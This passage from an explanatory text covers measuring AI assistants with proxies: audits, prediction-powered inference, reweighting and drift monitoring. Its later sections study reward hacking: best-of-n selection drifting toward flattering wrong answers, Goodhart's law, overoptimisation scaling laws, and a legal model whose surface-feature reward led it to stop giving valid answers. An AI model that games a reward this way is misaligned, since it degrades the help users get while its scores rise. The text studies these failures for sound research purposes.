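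If outcomes take two months, today's audit results also describe the assistant as it was two months ago. The company can draw a random sample every week so that new results keep arriving, and use a measurement that is available sooner while it waits. That measurement is another proxy, which the company should check against the final outcomes of the same cases. It can do this only if someone recorded the measurement at the time. *proxymate* reports that teams at Meta often had not logged the proxy in advance and had to wait for the outcomes of a new group of cases.

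Disagreement between auditors adds uncertainty that is separate from sampling error, and a larger audit wouldn't reduce it. Suppose two people independently judge the same 200 conversations. Both say "solved" in 106 cases and "unsolved" in 66, and they disagree on the other 28. The share of solved problems is 53% if both must agree and 67% if either judgement is enough. That range is about as wide as the 95% interval from sampling.

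The auditors should discuss disputed cases before voting on them. If one auditor counts a refund as solved when the company approves it and the other when the money arrives, the definition is unclear and the developers have to choose. If the definition is clear but the cases are hard, a third judgement on each can settle the count, though the company should still report how often the first two disagreed. Agreement doesn't prove the auditors are right, since both could accept a customer's polite "yes, thanks" too readily.

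### Combining the audit with the proxy

The company has 200 audited conversations and 20,000 thumbs. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, show how to use both. The method starts from a simple identity. For each conversation, let Y* be 1 if the assistant solved the problem and 0 if not, and let Y be 1 for a thumbs-up and 0 for a thumbs-down. Then

average of Y* = average of Y + average of (Y* − Y)

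The company knows the first average on the right for every rated conversation. It can estimate the second, the gap between target and proxy, from the audit:

estimate = (average of Y, all cases) + (average of Y* − average of Y, audited cases)

= 0.69 + (0.59 − 0.68) = 0.60

In the audit, the thumbs-up rate was 9 points higher than the actual success rate, so the method subtracts 9 points from the overall thumbs-up rate. If the audited cases are a random sample, the gap in the audit equals the true gap on average, and the estimate is unbiased however poor the proxy is. Survey statisticians have long used this calculation, which they call the "difference estimator". Angelopoulos and colleagues extend it to medians, regression coefficients and other quantities.

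A better proxy makes the estimate more precise. With N cases in total and n audits, the standard error is

√(variance of (Y* − Y) / n + variance of Y / N)

The second term is tiny when N is large. The variance in the first term is small if the proxy is nearly always right or always wrong by about the same amount. The thumbs differ from the outcome in 42 of the 200 audits, which gives a variance of 0.20, compared with 0.24 for the outcomes themselves, so the standard error falls only from 3.5 points to 3.2. Combining the 20,000 free ratings with about 170 audits gives the same precision as 200 audits alone, which saves the company about 30 phone calls.

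Angelopoulos and colleagues measured the savings on real data where the true values were known. They hid most of these values, then counted how many they had to reveal to reach a statistically significant result.

| What they estimated | Labelled cases needed, with predictions | Labelled cases needed, without | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Link between protein structure and chemical modification | 316 | 799 | 60% |
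| Share of galaxies with spiral arms | 189 | 449 | 58% |
| Deforestation in the Amazon | 21 | 35 | 40% |
| Link between age and income | 177 | 282 | 37% |
| Link between income and private health insurance | 5,569 | 6,653 | 16% |
| Median gene expression in yeast | 764 | 900 | 15% |

In all these cases, treating the predictions as if they were true gave an interval that missed the right answer.

A poor enough proxy can make the result less precise than the audit alone. Suppose the assistant solves only half of its problems and customers give a thumbs-up to 48% of its failures. The variance of Y* − Y is then 0.254, while that of the outcomes is 0.25. *PPI++* (2023) avoids this by adapting to the quality of the predictions. For an average, it multiplies the proxy by a number λ:

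estimate = (average of Y*, audited cases) + λ · (average of Y, all cases − average of Y, audited cases)

Setting λ to 0 ignores the proxy, and setting it to 1 gives the earlier method. Customers gave a thumbs-up to 68% of the audited conversations and 69% of all conversations, so the audit sample probably contained slightly too few solved problems. The best λ here is about 0.59, which raises the estimate from 59% to 59.6%. With the best λ and a large N, the share of audits saved is the square of the correlation between proxy and target. The correlation between thumbs and outcomes is 0.56, which saves about 31% of the audits. A correlation of 0.3 would save only 9%, and saving 80% would require a correlation of about 0.9.

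These calculations assume that nobody used the audited cases to build the proxy. If the company trained a model on the 200 outcomes and then measured its errors on the same 200, the errors would look too small. It could train on half and audit with the other half, but that wastes data. *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) instead trains several models, each on part of the labelled cases, and measures each model's errors on the cases it didn't see. The paper finds this consistently more powerful than a single split.

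Correction isn't always worthwhile, even with a random audit. *proxymate* proves that plain prediction-powered inference reduces the average squared error only if the proxy's bias exceeds the standard error of the audited gap. With 200 audits, that threshold is about 3.2 points. The thumbs are off by about 9 points, so correcting them is clearly worthwhile. If they were off by 1 point, the uncorrected rate would usually be closer to the truth. But the company estimates the bias from the same audit, and 200 cases are too few to reliably distinguish a bias of 3 points from none. Skipping the correction is therefore safest after a large audit.

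### When the audited cases are unrepresentative

An audit doesn't have to give every case the same chance of being selected. Suppose billing disputes make up 30% of conversations, and the company wants to study them closely. It audits 160 disputes and 40 other conversations, and finds that the assistant solved 25% of the disputes and 75% of the rest. The raw success rate is only 35%, because disputes make up 80% of the audit.

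Importance weighting corrects for this. Each audited case gets a weight equal to the share of its kind in the population, p(x), divided by its share in the audit, q(x):

w(x) = p(x) / q(x)

A dispute gets a weight of 0.3/0.8 = 0.375, and any other conversation gets 0.7/0.2 = 3.5. The weighted success rate is 0.3 × 25% + 0.7 × 75% = 60%. The company can also use these weights in prediction-powered inference by applying them to the gap between outcome and thumb.

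The price is a loss of precision, because the result now depends heavily on 40 conversations. The effective sample size, a formula from the survey statistician Leslie Kish, gives a rough idea of the loss:

effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

The effective sample size for this audit is 200²/512.5, or about 78, so the 200 phone calls give about as much information on the overall rate as 78 calls to randomly chosen customers.

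The weights here are reliable because the company set the sampling rates itself. Suppose instead that it audited 200 complaints, which happened to include 160 billing disputes. It could calculate the same weights, but they would correct only for the topic. Customers probably complain more often when the assistant has failed, so even within a topic the audited cases would be worse than average. *proxymate* calls weights calculated this way "modeled weights". They are right only if audited and unaudited cases with the same recorded details have the same chance of each outcome and label. Every kind of case must also have some chance of being audited, because weighting cannot account for kinds the company never audits.

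### Four levels of checks at Meta

*proxymate*, a paper and open-source software package, puts these checks in order. At the first of its four levels, representativity, developers compare the audited cases with the population. For each recorded detail, such as conversation length, they divide the difference between the two averages by the standard deviation and treat a result below 0.1 as negligible. If the result is larger, they apply weights and check the effective sample size. If that is too small, they can collect more labels where these are missing, narrow the population, report only on well-covered groups, or give a range of answers under different assumptions.

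At the unit level, developers compare the proxy with the target in individual cases to check whether it is too high or too low on average and whether it distinguishes cases with different outcomes. They can subtract a constant bias. They can also recalibrate the proxy. Using the rates from the support audit, for example, they would read a thumbs-up as a 78% chance that the problem was solved and a thumbs-down as a 19% chance. But they still couldn't tell which thumbs-up ratings came from failures. If the proxy can't distinguish good cases from bad, developers need a different one.

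An audit at the estimate level checks whether the proxy gives the right total or average. The proxy can pass this check even if many individual labels are wrong. If 10% of conversations were failures with a thumbs-up and another 10% were successes with a thumbs-down, the errors would cancel and the thumbs-up rate would equal the success rate. If the errors don't cancel, prediction-powered inference can correct the average.

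The domain level concerns whether the relation between proxy and target holds across domains, which are settings with their own data, such as months, countries or experiments. Developers compare the proxy's answer with the true one in past domains, then decide how far to trust the proxy in a new domain where they have no outcome data.

Two of Meta's cases show how the levels can disagree. The company altered the figures for confidentiality but says their relative sizes and the conclusions are unchanged. Nobody outside Meta can check the figures, so the cases are better evidence of how the procedure works than of how accurate it is.

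In the first case, a financial risk team ran experiments to see how changes affected nonpayment, which takes at least 60 days to measure. The team wanted to know if it could instead use a model's immediate predictions of the final outcome, so it looked back at 22 experiments with 27 comparisons. The predictions were too noisy to pass the tests of precision for individual cases. Across the comparisons, however, the predicted effects accounted for 82% of the variation in the measured effects, and the two had the same direction in 23 of the 27. The size of the effects was harder to predict. When the team predicted each comparison's effect from the others, the average error was 0.84, about twice the typical standard error of 0.41.

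The team decided to use the predictions to judge whether a change helps or harms, and to wait for the real outcomes when it needs the exact effect. This seems reasonable, though the predicted direction was wrong in about one comparison in seven. Some of those effects may have been close to zero, where chance alone can reverse the sign. The policy now covers about 300 experiments a year, so even a modest error rate could affect dozens of decisions.

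The second case was an attempt to measure how common scams were among more than a million accounts on a messaging platform. Experts had reviewed about 42,000 accounts, but these came from a queue that heavily overrepresented suspicious accounts. In the queue, 31.9% were scams. Reweighting the reviewed accounts to resemble the whole platform lowered the estimate to 3.0%.

The team tested three proxies, one based on human review at larger scale and two on language models. The first agreed closely with the experts on the raw sample, but after reweighting it caught only 17.3% of scams. The other two caught about 30%. Prediction-powered inference without the weights gave an estimate of 10.7% for the first proxy, more than three times the weighted estimate, because the method had corrected the proxy to match the queue, which was unlike the platform. The team rejected all three proxies and began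 work on a combination of several.

The 3.0% estimate is uncertain. The weights varied so much that the sample failed the test of effective sample size, and *proxymate* describes the figure as the best available estimate under its assumptions and "not ground truth". There is strong evidence that the raw 31.9% is far too high, because the queue was full of flagged accounts, but much weaker evidence that the true figure is near 3% rather than 2% or 6%. A small random sample of the whole platform would test the estimate directly, although if scams are rare, the experts would spend most of their time on harmless accounts.

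### Gaps that vary between domains

A company that can't audit every month might reuse an old correction. This works only if the gap between proxy and target stays the same. Wilkins-Reeves, Darmon and Sinha (2026), in *Estimate Level Adjustment For Inference With Proxies Under Random Distribution Shifts*, treat the gap in a new domain as a random draw from the same distribution as past gaps. If s is the standard error of the new proxy average and γ is the true spread of the gaps between domains, the 95% interval is

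(new proxy average − average past gap) ± 1.96 · √(s² + γ²)

The estimate of γ² is the variance of the past gaps minus the part that comes from sampling error in the audits, or zero if that difference is negative.

Suppose the support company audited 200 conversations in each of five past months, and the thumbs-up rate exceeded the success rate by 2, 12, 5, 15 and 11 points. The average gap is 9 points, and the variance of the gaps is 22.8. Sampling error accounts for about 10.1 of that, which leaves 12.7, so γ is about 3.6 points. In a new month with 69% thumbs-up and no audit, the estimated success rate is 60%, with a margin of 7 points. Collecting more ratings wouldn't help, because the thumbs-up rate already has a margin of less than 1 point and nearly all the uncertainty is about the gap.

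Five months are too few to estimate that uncertainty well. If the company had started its audits a month later and missed the gap of 2 points, the same calculation would give γ as 1.8 points and a margin of 3.5, halving the interval. The formula also tends to understate the spread when there are few domains, and it treats the average gap as if it were known exactly.

Wilkins-Reeves and colleagues offer a partial remedy called the domain bootstrap. It repeatedly draws a random set of the past domains, allowing repeats, and recalculates the average gap and its spread each time. The final interval reflects how much these results vary, but resampling can't add variation that was absent from the past months. In simulations with five domains, the simple formula could produce intervals that contained the true value too rarely, and the bootstrap reduced this problem. The problem was much smaller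 with 25 domains. *proxymate* treats checks across fewer than five domains as unreliable and recommends the bootstrap for up to about 30.

The simulations also show why a larger dataset can be misleading. When the relation between proxy and target differed between domains, ordinary prediction-powered intervals contained the true value less often as the number of cases grew, because the intervals became narrower but stayed centred in the wrong place.

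The researchers then tried the adjustment on comments from 25 online publications, using a language model's judgements as the proxy for human labels of toxicity. For each publication, they compared an interval from the proxy with one from the human labels. The two overlapped in 64% of publications without the adjustment and in 96% with it. In a set of experiments with long-term outcomes, the overlap rose from 68% to 100%. The adjusted intervals were 1.3 times as wide as those from the human labels in the first test, and 2.9 times as wide as those from the true outcomes in the second. Overlap is a lenient standard, and wider intervals overlap more easily, so these results are weaker evidence than the simulations, in which the researchers knew the true values.

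The method also can't account for a change unlike any in its history. If an app redesign changes how customers give ratings, the gaps from earlier months may be irrelevant, and a new audit would be much more useful than a wider interval.

### Watching the error rate over time

If a company audits every week and tests for a decline each time, false alarms will accumulate, as they do with weekly tests of the inputs. Adding each week's results to the earlier ones and testing the total again doesn't solve the problem, because an ordinary confidence interval is designed for data that are tested only once.

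Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, solve this with a confidence sequence, a series of bounds that are very likely to hold at every moment simultaneously. The developers calculate an upper bound U on the error rate in the reference period, and choose a tolerance ε for the increase they are willing to ignore. As new outcomes arrive, they update a lower bound L on the average error rate since monitoring began. They raise an alarm when

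L > U + ε

If the true increase never exceeds the tolerance, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most the sum of the two bounds' error rates, for example 2.5% + 2.5% = 5%. This holds no matter how often the developers check. The outcomes can arrive late or in batches, and the method requires no assumption about the kind of shift.

The tolerance and the size of the reference audit determine which declines the company can detect. Suppose 1,000 reference audits found 40% of problems unsolved, so that U is about 43%, and ε is 5 points. The alarm then requires a lower bound above 48%. If the share of unsolved problems rises to 50%, the company would need about 2,400 new audits for an even chance of triggering the alarm with an ordinary one-time bound, and more with a confidence sequence. With no tolerance, it would need only about 200 for the one-time bound. With the 5-point tolerance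 but only 200 reference audits, U would be about 47% and the threshold 52%, so the company would be very unlikely ever to detect the rise.

Because the method uses outcomes, it can avoid raising an alarm over harmless changes that would set off a monitor of the inputs. Podkopaev and Ramdas trained a model on handwritten digits and then gave it altered images, tolerating a rise in its error rate of up to 10 percentage points. Of the alterations they tried, only shifting the digit's position consistently raised the alarm. Blurring the image or drawing a zigzag across it did not, although a shifted digit looks less damaged to a person. To get this benefit, the support company would have to supply audited outcomes rather than new thumbs ratings.

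An average over the whole period can be slow to reflect a sudden decline. If the assistant fails in 40% of cases for 40 weeks and then in 60% for 10 weeks, the average over all 50 weeks is only 44%. Podkopaev and Ramdas describe an alternative in which developers start a new test at every step and raise an alarm as soon as any of the tests does. Tests that started recently exclude the earlier, better weeks, but false alarms become inevitable over a long enough period. If each test has a 1% false-alarm rate and developers start one a week, the average time to a false alarm is at least 100 weeks.

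## How optimising a reward moves a system outside the data behind it

New customers, stricter refund rules and a redesigned app cause shifts from outside the assistant, but training the assistant on a reward also causes a shift. A reward model learns from responses that one version of the assistant wrote, and developers then use the reward model's scores to train the assistant to write different ones. After enough training, most responses may be of a kind that was rare in the reward model's data.

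The input to a reward model is a prompt together with a response. If ρ(x) is the probability that a customer sends message x, and π(a|x) is the probability that the assistant gives response a, then

P(x, a) = ρ(x) · π(a|x)

Training changes the policy π, so the reward model's inputs change even if customers send the same messages as before. The true value of any particular response can stay the same, so this is a covariate shift. It is a policy-induced shift because the change in the policy causes it.

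A rise in refund requests is as likely to bring in responses that the reward model scores too low as responses that it scores too high. Training, by contrast, makes high-scoring responses more common, whether they are good or overrated. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes how strong optimisation pushes a policy towards outputs that were rare in the evaluator's training data, where superficial signs of quality largely determine the score.

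### Choosing the best of n responses

The simplest way to optimise a reward is best-of-n sampling, which doesn't require training the policy. The assistant writes n responses to a message, the reward model scores them, and the customer gets the one with the highest score. A larger n means stronger optimisation.

Suppose 30% of the assistant's responses are good, with a true value and a proxy score of 1. Another 69% are ordinary and get 0 for both. The remaining 1% are flattering and wrong, with a true value of −1 and a proxy score of 2. The correlation between proxy score and true value is about 0.81. When one of two randomly drawn responses is truly better, it also has the higher score 95% of the time, and most developers would be happy with this reward model.

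The customer gets a flattering response if at least one of the n responses is flattering, which has probability 1 − 0.99ⁿ. They get an ordinary one only if all n are ordinary, which has probability 0.69ⁿ. Otherwise they get a good one, with probability 0.99ⁿ − 0.69ⁿ. The averages are therefore

true value = (0.99ⁿ − 0.69ⁿ) − (1 − 0.99ⁿ) = 2 · 0.99ⁿ − 0.69ⁿ − 1

proxy score = (0.99ⁿ − 0.69ⁿ) + 2 · (1 − 0.99ⁿ) = 2 − 0.99ⁿ − 0.69ⁿ

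| n | Chosen responses that are flattering | Average proxy score | Average true value | Correlation among chosen responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.32 | 0.29 | 0.81 |
| 2 | 2% | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.70 |
| 4 | 4% | 0.81 | 0.69 | 0.35 |
| 8 | 8% | 1.03 | 0.79 | −0.48 |
| 64 | 47% | 1.47 | 0.05 | −1.00 |
| 128 | 72% | 1.72 | −0.45 | −1.00 |

At first, selection mostly replaces ordinary responses with good ones. By n = 8, few ordinary responses are left to replace, and from then on selection mainly replaces good responses with flattering ones. From n = 44, customers are worse off than if the company had sent the first response without scoring it, although the proxy score rises throughout.

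Only the mix of responses changes from row to row. The reward model is the same in every row, and so are the score and true value of each kind of response.

### Why a low average error is not enough

Regret is the true value of the best possible policy minus the true value of the policy that optimisation produces. In the example, the best possible policy always gives a good response and has a true value of 1. The policy with the highest proxy score always gives a flattering response and has a true value of −1, so its regret is 2.

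A more accurate reward model doesn't necessarily reduce this. The proxy is wrong only about flattering responses, by 3 points, so its mean squared error is 0.01 × 3² = 0.09. If one response in 10,000 were flattering, instead of one in 100, the error would fall to 0.0009, but the policy with the highest score would still always flatter and its regret would still be 2. Reaching that policy would take more optimisation. An even chance of choosing a flattering response requires an n of about 69 in the original example and about 6,900 in the new one. The KL divergence of an always-flattering policy from the original policy only doubles, from log(1/0.01) = 4.6 to 9.2, when the error falls a hundredfold.

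Regret is certain to be low if the error is small for every possible response. If no score is wrong by more than δ, then

true value of chosen policy ≥ its proxy score − δ ≥ proxy score of best policy − δ ≥ true value of best policy − 2δ

The middle step holds because the chosen policy has the highest proxy score. Regret is therefore at most 2δ. But a held-out test measures the average error on the old policy's responses, which can be tiny even when δ is 3.

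The average error under the old policy is more useful when the new policy stays close to the old one. If the new policy gives no response more than C times as often as the old one did, its average absolute error is at most C times as large. For best-of-n sampling, C is n, because the assistant can choose a response only if it comes up in one of n draws. The average absolute error in the example starts at 0.03, so at n = 8 it can be at most 0.24, and it is actually 0.23. At n = 128 the limit is 3.84, which is larger than any single error and so doesn't constrain the average.

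Reward models fitted to comparisons have the same weakness. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) cites a 2023 result by Zhu and others for rewards that are a weighted sum of known features. The standard fit converges to the right weights with enough comparisons. A policy trained on the fitted reward can still fail, whereas one trained on a deliberately pessimistic estimate of the reward succeeds if the data cover the relevant responses.

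### Four variants of Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to break down when people use them for control. The popular version, now known as Goodhart's law, is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this happens.

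| Variant | How the measure fails | Example for the support company | What shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Choosing high scores also chooses lucky errors | Some top-rated replies went to customers who were in a good mood | The mix of responses |
| Extremal | Selection reaches cases where the old relation between score and target no longer holds | Longer replies were better in the training data, but the assistant now writes pages | The mix of responses, into a region with a different relation |
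| Causal | An action breaks the link between score and target | The company hides the thumbs-down button | The measurement or the target |
| Adversarial | Someone with other goals exploits the measure | A contractor who earns a bonus for high ratings asks friends to click thumbs-up | Any of these |

In the regressional variant, the score is the true value plus unrelated noise. If both follow a normal distribution, the expected true value of a response with score m is

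average true value + (m − average score) · V / (V + N)

where V is the variance of the true values and N is the variance of the noise. If the two variances are equal, a response that scores 2 points above average is on average only 1 point better. This disappoints anyone who took the score at face value, but a higher score still means a better response. Regressional error of this kind can't explain a true value that rises and then falls.

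*Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of problems in designing AI agents, suggests that this variant may be the easiest to beat, because we can use Bayes' rule to work out how far to mark down a high score. Manheim and Garrabrant call this variant unavoidable. Both claims are right, because marking down every score by the same formula gives an unbiased forecast but leaves the ranking unchanged, so the assistant still chooses the same imperfect response.

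The outcome also depends on how common large gaps between the measure and the true goal are. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, in which further optimisation is useless for the true goal, from a strong form, in which it does harm. They prove that the form depends on the tail of the gap's distribution. Long tails, where very large gaps are more common than under a normal distribution, favour the strong form.

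The best-of-n example illustrates the extremal variant. Up to a score of 1, a higher score means a better response, but responses that score 2 are the worst of all. A developer who had tested the reward model only on responses scoring 0 or 1 would have had no warning of this. *Embedded Agency* notes that the extremal variant is harder to anticipate than the regressional one because the system's behaviour can change sharply as optimisation gets stronger.

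Manheim and Garrabrant describe two reasons a relationship found in the data can fail outside it. The model may be too simple, so that it fits well over the range of the data and badly beyond it, as a straight line fitted to the start of a curve does. Or the relationship itself may change. For example, wind speed varies with height in one way near the ground and in another above a certain layer of the atmosphere, so even a perfect model of the lower region would fail in the upper one.

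Regressional and extremal failures can arise from selection alone, while causal failures require someone to intervene in the system. If a teacher alters some grades, the grades become a worse measure of what students know, which is a measurement shift. If people build many windmills at a site because it is windy, the windmills can slow the wind, which is a target change. In adversarial failures, another agent does the selecting or intervening for its own reasons. These variants often occur together, so a developer needs to work out which of them could produce the problem at hand. Collecting more comparisons might fix an extremal failure caused by sparse data, but it wouldn't help if a company had hidden the thumbs-down button.

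### Can a proxy be safe to optimise?

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, look for proxies that could never mislead, however hard anyone optimised them. Let J(π) be the average proxy reward of a policy π, and J*(π) its average true reward. The two rewards are hackable if there are policies π and π′ with

J(π) < J(π′) and J*(π) > J*(π′)

A proxy is unhackable if no change from one policy π to another policy π′ would raise the proxy reward and lower the true reward.

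In one example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to the owner. A proxy that gives a point for the attic alone is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, which are worth more together. A proxy that gives a point each for the attic and the bedroom is unhackable. To score higher on it, the robot must clean at least one more of those two rooms, which gains the owner at least 1 point, and neglecting the kitchen loses at most 1 point. This holds only because the kitchen is worth no more than either of the counted rooms. Counting every room doesn't guarantee an unhackable proxy. If the rooms are really worth 1, 1.5 and 3 points and the proxy gives 1 point for each, it is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic and bedroom above cleaning the kitchen, which is worth more than both together.

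Even the good proxy fails once the robot can act at random. A robot that always cleans only the attic earns 1 point on both the proxy and the true reward. One that always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic 90% of the time earns 0.9 on the proxy but 1.9 on the true reward. Switching from the second policy to the first raises the proxy but cuts the true reward by almost half.

Skalse and colleagues prove that over the set of all policies, including randomised ones, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is the same for all policies. The argument is easiest for policies that can toss a coin at the start and remember the result. Suppose the two rewards agree on the best policy and the worst, and consider mixtures that follow the best policy with some probability and the worst otherwise. Under each reward, every other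 policy earns the same as one of these mixtures. Suppose some policy earns the same proxy reward as the mixture that follows the best policy 70% of the time, but the same true reward as the 50% mixture. The proxy then ranks that policy above the 60% mixture and the true reward ranks it below, so the proxy is hackable. To rule out such reversals, the two percentages must match for every policy, and then the two rewards give the same ranking.

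This result is relevant to language models because they give a probability to each of many responses. Considering only policies that already do well on the proxy doesn't help either. Skalse and colleagues conclude that learned rewards may be best viewed as aids to learning a policy rather than specifications to optimise.

Their definition is very strict, as they acknowledge. A reversal of any size between any two policies makes a proxy hackable, even if training would never reach either policy. The flattery example is hackable, yet choosing the best of 8 responses raises the true value from 0.29 to 0.79. The theorem rules out a guarantee for unlimited optimisation of an imperfect proxy, but developers also need measurements of how far they can optimise a given proxy before the true value falls.

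### Measuring the rise and fall

By 2022, researchers had often seen systems get worse as their reward rose, but measuring the effect carefully would have required a great many human judgements. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people and treated its scores, the "gold" reward, as the truth. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of its judgements between pairs of responses. They then optimised a language model from the GPT-3 family against each proxy and tracked the gold score, which took very little computation.

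They optimised in two ways, with best-of-n sampling and with reinforcement learning. For both, they measured how far the policy had moved by d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. In best-of-n sampling, the divergence has a simple formula if no two responses tie:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

Choosing the best of 8 gives a divergence of 1.2, and choosing the best of 60,000 gives about 10. The gold reward followed a different curve for each method:

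best-of-n: R(d) = d · (α − β · d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d · (α − β · log d)

α sets how quickly the gold reward rises at first, and β sets how strongly it bends down again. For best-of-n, the peak is at d = α/(2β). If α were 1 and β were 0.2, the gold reward would peak at a divergence of 6.25, or an n of about 1,400, and fall back to its starting value at a divergence of 25. For reinforcement learning, the peak is at d = e^(α/β − 1).

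Gao and colleagues chose these formulas because they fitted the data, and did not derive them from a theory. They settled on the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000. The proxy score kept rising roughly in line with d, but they found no simple formula that fitted it closely.

Larger proxy models had smaller values of β in both methods, so the gold reward declined more slowly. More data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies did little better than chance. Proxies with the same held-out loss seemed to withstand optimisation about equally well, whether they reached that loss through a larger model or more data. Gao and colleagues call this weak evidence. The result is consistent with the argument about regret, since held-out loss can be a fair guide when the reward models are similar and their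 data come from the same source.

A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Reinforcement learning also needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same effect. KL divergence is therefore a poor way to compare methods, and a limit that is safe for one could be far too loose or too strict for another.

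Gao and colleagues link the two numbers to variants of Goodhart's law. They attribute part of the gap between proxy and gold scores at the start of the curve to regressional error. They attribute the later fall in the gold score mainly to extremal error, as the policy leaves the range of the proxy's training data. This interpretation is plausible, but they did not test it separately. They considered their models too weak to manipulate the proxy deliberately, and warned that the curves might no longer hold for models that could do so.

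The main limitation is that the gold reward is itself a reward model of the same design as the proxies, so the experiment measures the gap between two models. It leaves out any gap between human judgements and what people really want.

Later work found the same rise and fall in direct alignment methods, which train a policy on human comparisons without fitting a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning curve also fits these methods, with GPT-4's judgements of which response is better in place of the gold score. The curve's typical error was half that of a quadratic in the KL divergence, but a quadratic in d, the best-of-n formula, fitted about as well as the curve. So the evidence for a rise and fall is much stronger than for any exact formula.

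Gao and colleagues had not found a clear rule for the amount of data. In September 2026, Aouad and colleagues proposed one. In their theory, the true rewards of possible responses follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and a share p of those responses is relevant to any given prompt. With M comparisons and a divergence of at most K, the average gain over the starting policy is at most

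σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

In the formula, K limits how selective the policy can be, which is why the gold reward first rises in line with √K. M limits how many responses the data contain any information about. Once K exceeds the formula's second term, increasing K further can't raise the ceiling and risks exploiting errors in the proxy. Collecting ten times as many comparisons raises the largest useful K by only about 2.3, just as a kind of flattery that is ten times rarer adds 2.3 to the distance in the earlier example.

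They tested this with a gold reward model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, each trained on a number of comparisons, M, between 600 and 300,000. For each proxy, they found the highest gold reward reached at any n up to 8,192. For the smallest proxy, this peak followed √(log M) closely, with an R² of 0.992, compared with 0.803 for √M and 0.571 for M. Log M fitted almost as well, at 0.990, so the experiment can't distinguish between the two. Either way, the peak rises slowly with more comparisons, since going from 600 to 300,000 multiplies √(log M) by only 1.4. The experiments used the gold model in place of people, and they reweighted or selected existing responses without training a policy, so the rule for choosing K remains untested in ordinary RLHF.

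### Signs in a training run

The proxy score rises in both good and bad training runs, so developers need other signs to tell them apart. The most direct sign is the true reward on held-out prompts. If it flattens or falls while the proxy score keeps rising, the extra proxy reward probably comes from errors in the proxy. A flat true reward can also mean that nearly every response is already good, so developers need to check its level as well as its trend.

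The company has to measure the true reward by auditing responses that the current policy wrote. Suppose it audited 200 random responses before optimising. About 2 of them would be flattering, and there is a 13% chance that none would be. Under best-of-128 sampling, 72% of responses are flattering, so each of those 2 cases would need a weight of about 72. The old audit would then have an effective sample size of about 4 new responses.

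Another sign is a falling correlation between the proxy and the true reward among the policy's current responses. In the best-of-n example, the correlation fell from 0.81 to 0.35 by n = 4, while the true value was still rising, and was negative by n = 8, where the true value peaked. A falling correlation can therefore give an early warning, but it can also be a false alarm. When most responses are good, their true values hardly differ, so small errors account for more of the variation in scores. Developers who see the correlation fall should read some of the highest-scoring responses before deciding whether to stop.

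Disagreement between reward models is easier to monitor because it requires no new audits. Developers can fit several reward models to different random samples of the comparisons. Where the data are plentiful, the models should give similar scores. Where the data are thin, each score depends on the few examples that model was fitted to, so the scores should spread out. If the spread grows during training, the policy is probably moving to where the data are thin. But the models can all share an error. If the people who made the comparisons liked flattery, every model would score it highly and the spread would stay small.

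The tests for shifts in the inputs are less useful here because they would detect that the responses had changed, and training is supposed to change them.

How often developers check the true reward also matters. Skalse and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which the true reward rose with the proxy and then suddenly collapsed. In one set of experiments, reward hacking appeared in five of nine environments with deliberately imperfect rewards. A developer who checked the true reward only at the start and end of a run that collapsed would learn that something had gone wrong, but not which version to restore.

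### A legal model that stopped answering

In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) recorded several of these signs in a small experiment on legal questions. They trained Qwen3-8B, an open language model, with a reward for three surface features: number of citations, amount of legal jargon and response length. The reward did not depend on whether the answer was right. They also tracked a true reward, which they did not use in training. It was 1 for a correct yes or no, −1 for a wrong one, and 0 if the response contained no answer in the required form.

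Over the run, the smoothed proxy reward rose from −0.5 to 1.7, while the true reward stayed close to zero. The correlation between them, measured over a moving window, also stayed near zero, ending at −0.02. On 320 held-out questions, accuracy fell from 50% to 7%.

The true reward stayed nearly flat, which hid most of this collapse. Before training, the model got 160 questions right and 128 wrong, and gave no valid answer to 32, for an average reward of 0.10. Afterwards it got 23 right and 12 wrong, and gave no valid answer to 285, for an average of 0.03. A model that guesses every answer and a model that never answers both average zero. The share of valid answers was a far clearer warning, falling from 90% to 11%. Accuracy on a held-out set of only 84 questions also fell early, from 50% to 33% between steps 15 and 45 of 476.

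Many of the trained model's responses may have been cut off before they reached an answer. The prompt asked for the answer on the last line, and responses could be no longer than 256 tokens, the word fragments that a language model writes one at a time. The reward kept increasing with length beyond that limit, and average length rose from 136 tokens to about 250. This explanation is simpler than Sahoo and Shenk's, which is that the model learned not to commit itself, but they acknowledge that they can't distinguish between the two without testing the trained model under a higher limit. Under either explanation, the model earned more reward by being less useful. The experiment used only one model and one random seed.

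The study is weaker evidence about policy-induced shift because the legal proxy seems to have been a bad guide from the beginning. The correlation was never clearly above zero, whereas the proxy in Gao and colleagues' experiments was a good guide at first and became a bad one as the policy moved. Applying the Oracle Test would have revealed the problem with the legal proxy, since even a perfect count of citations and jargon doesn't measure whether an answer is right.

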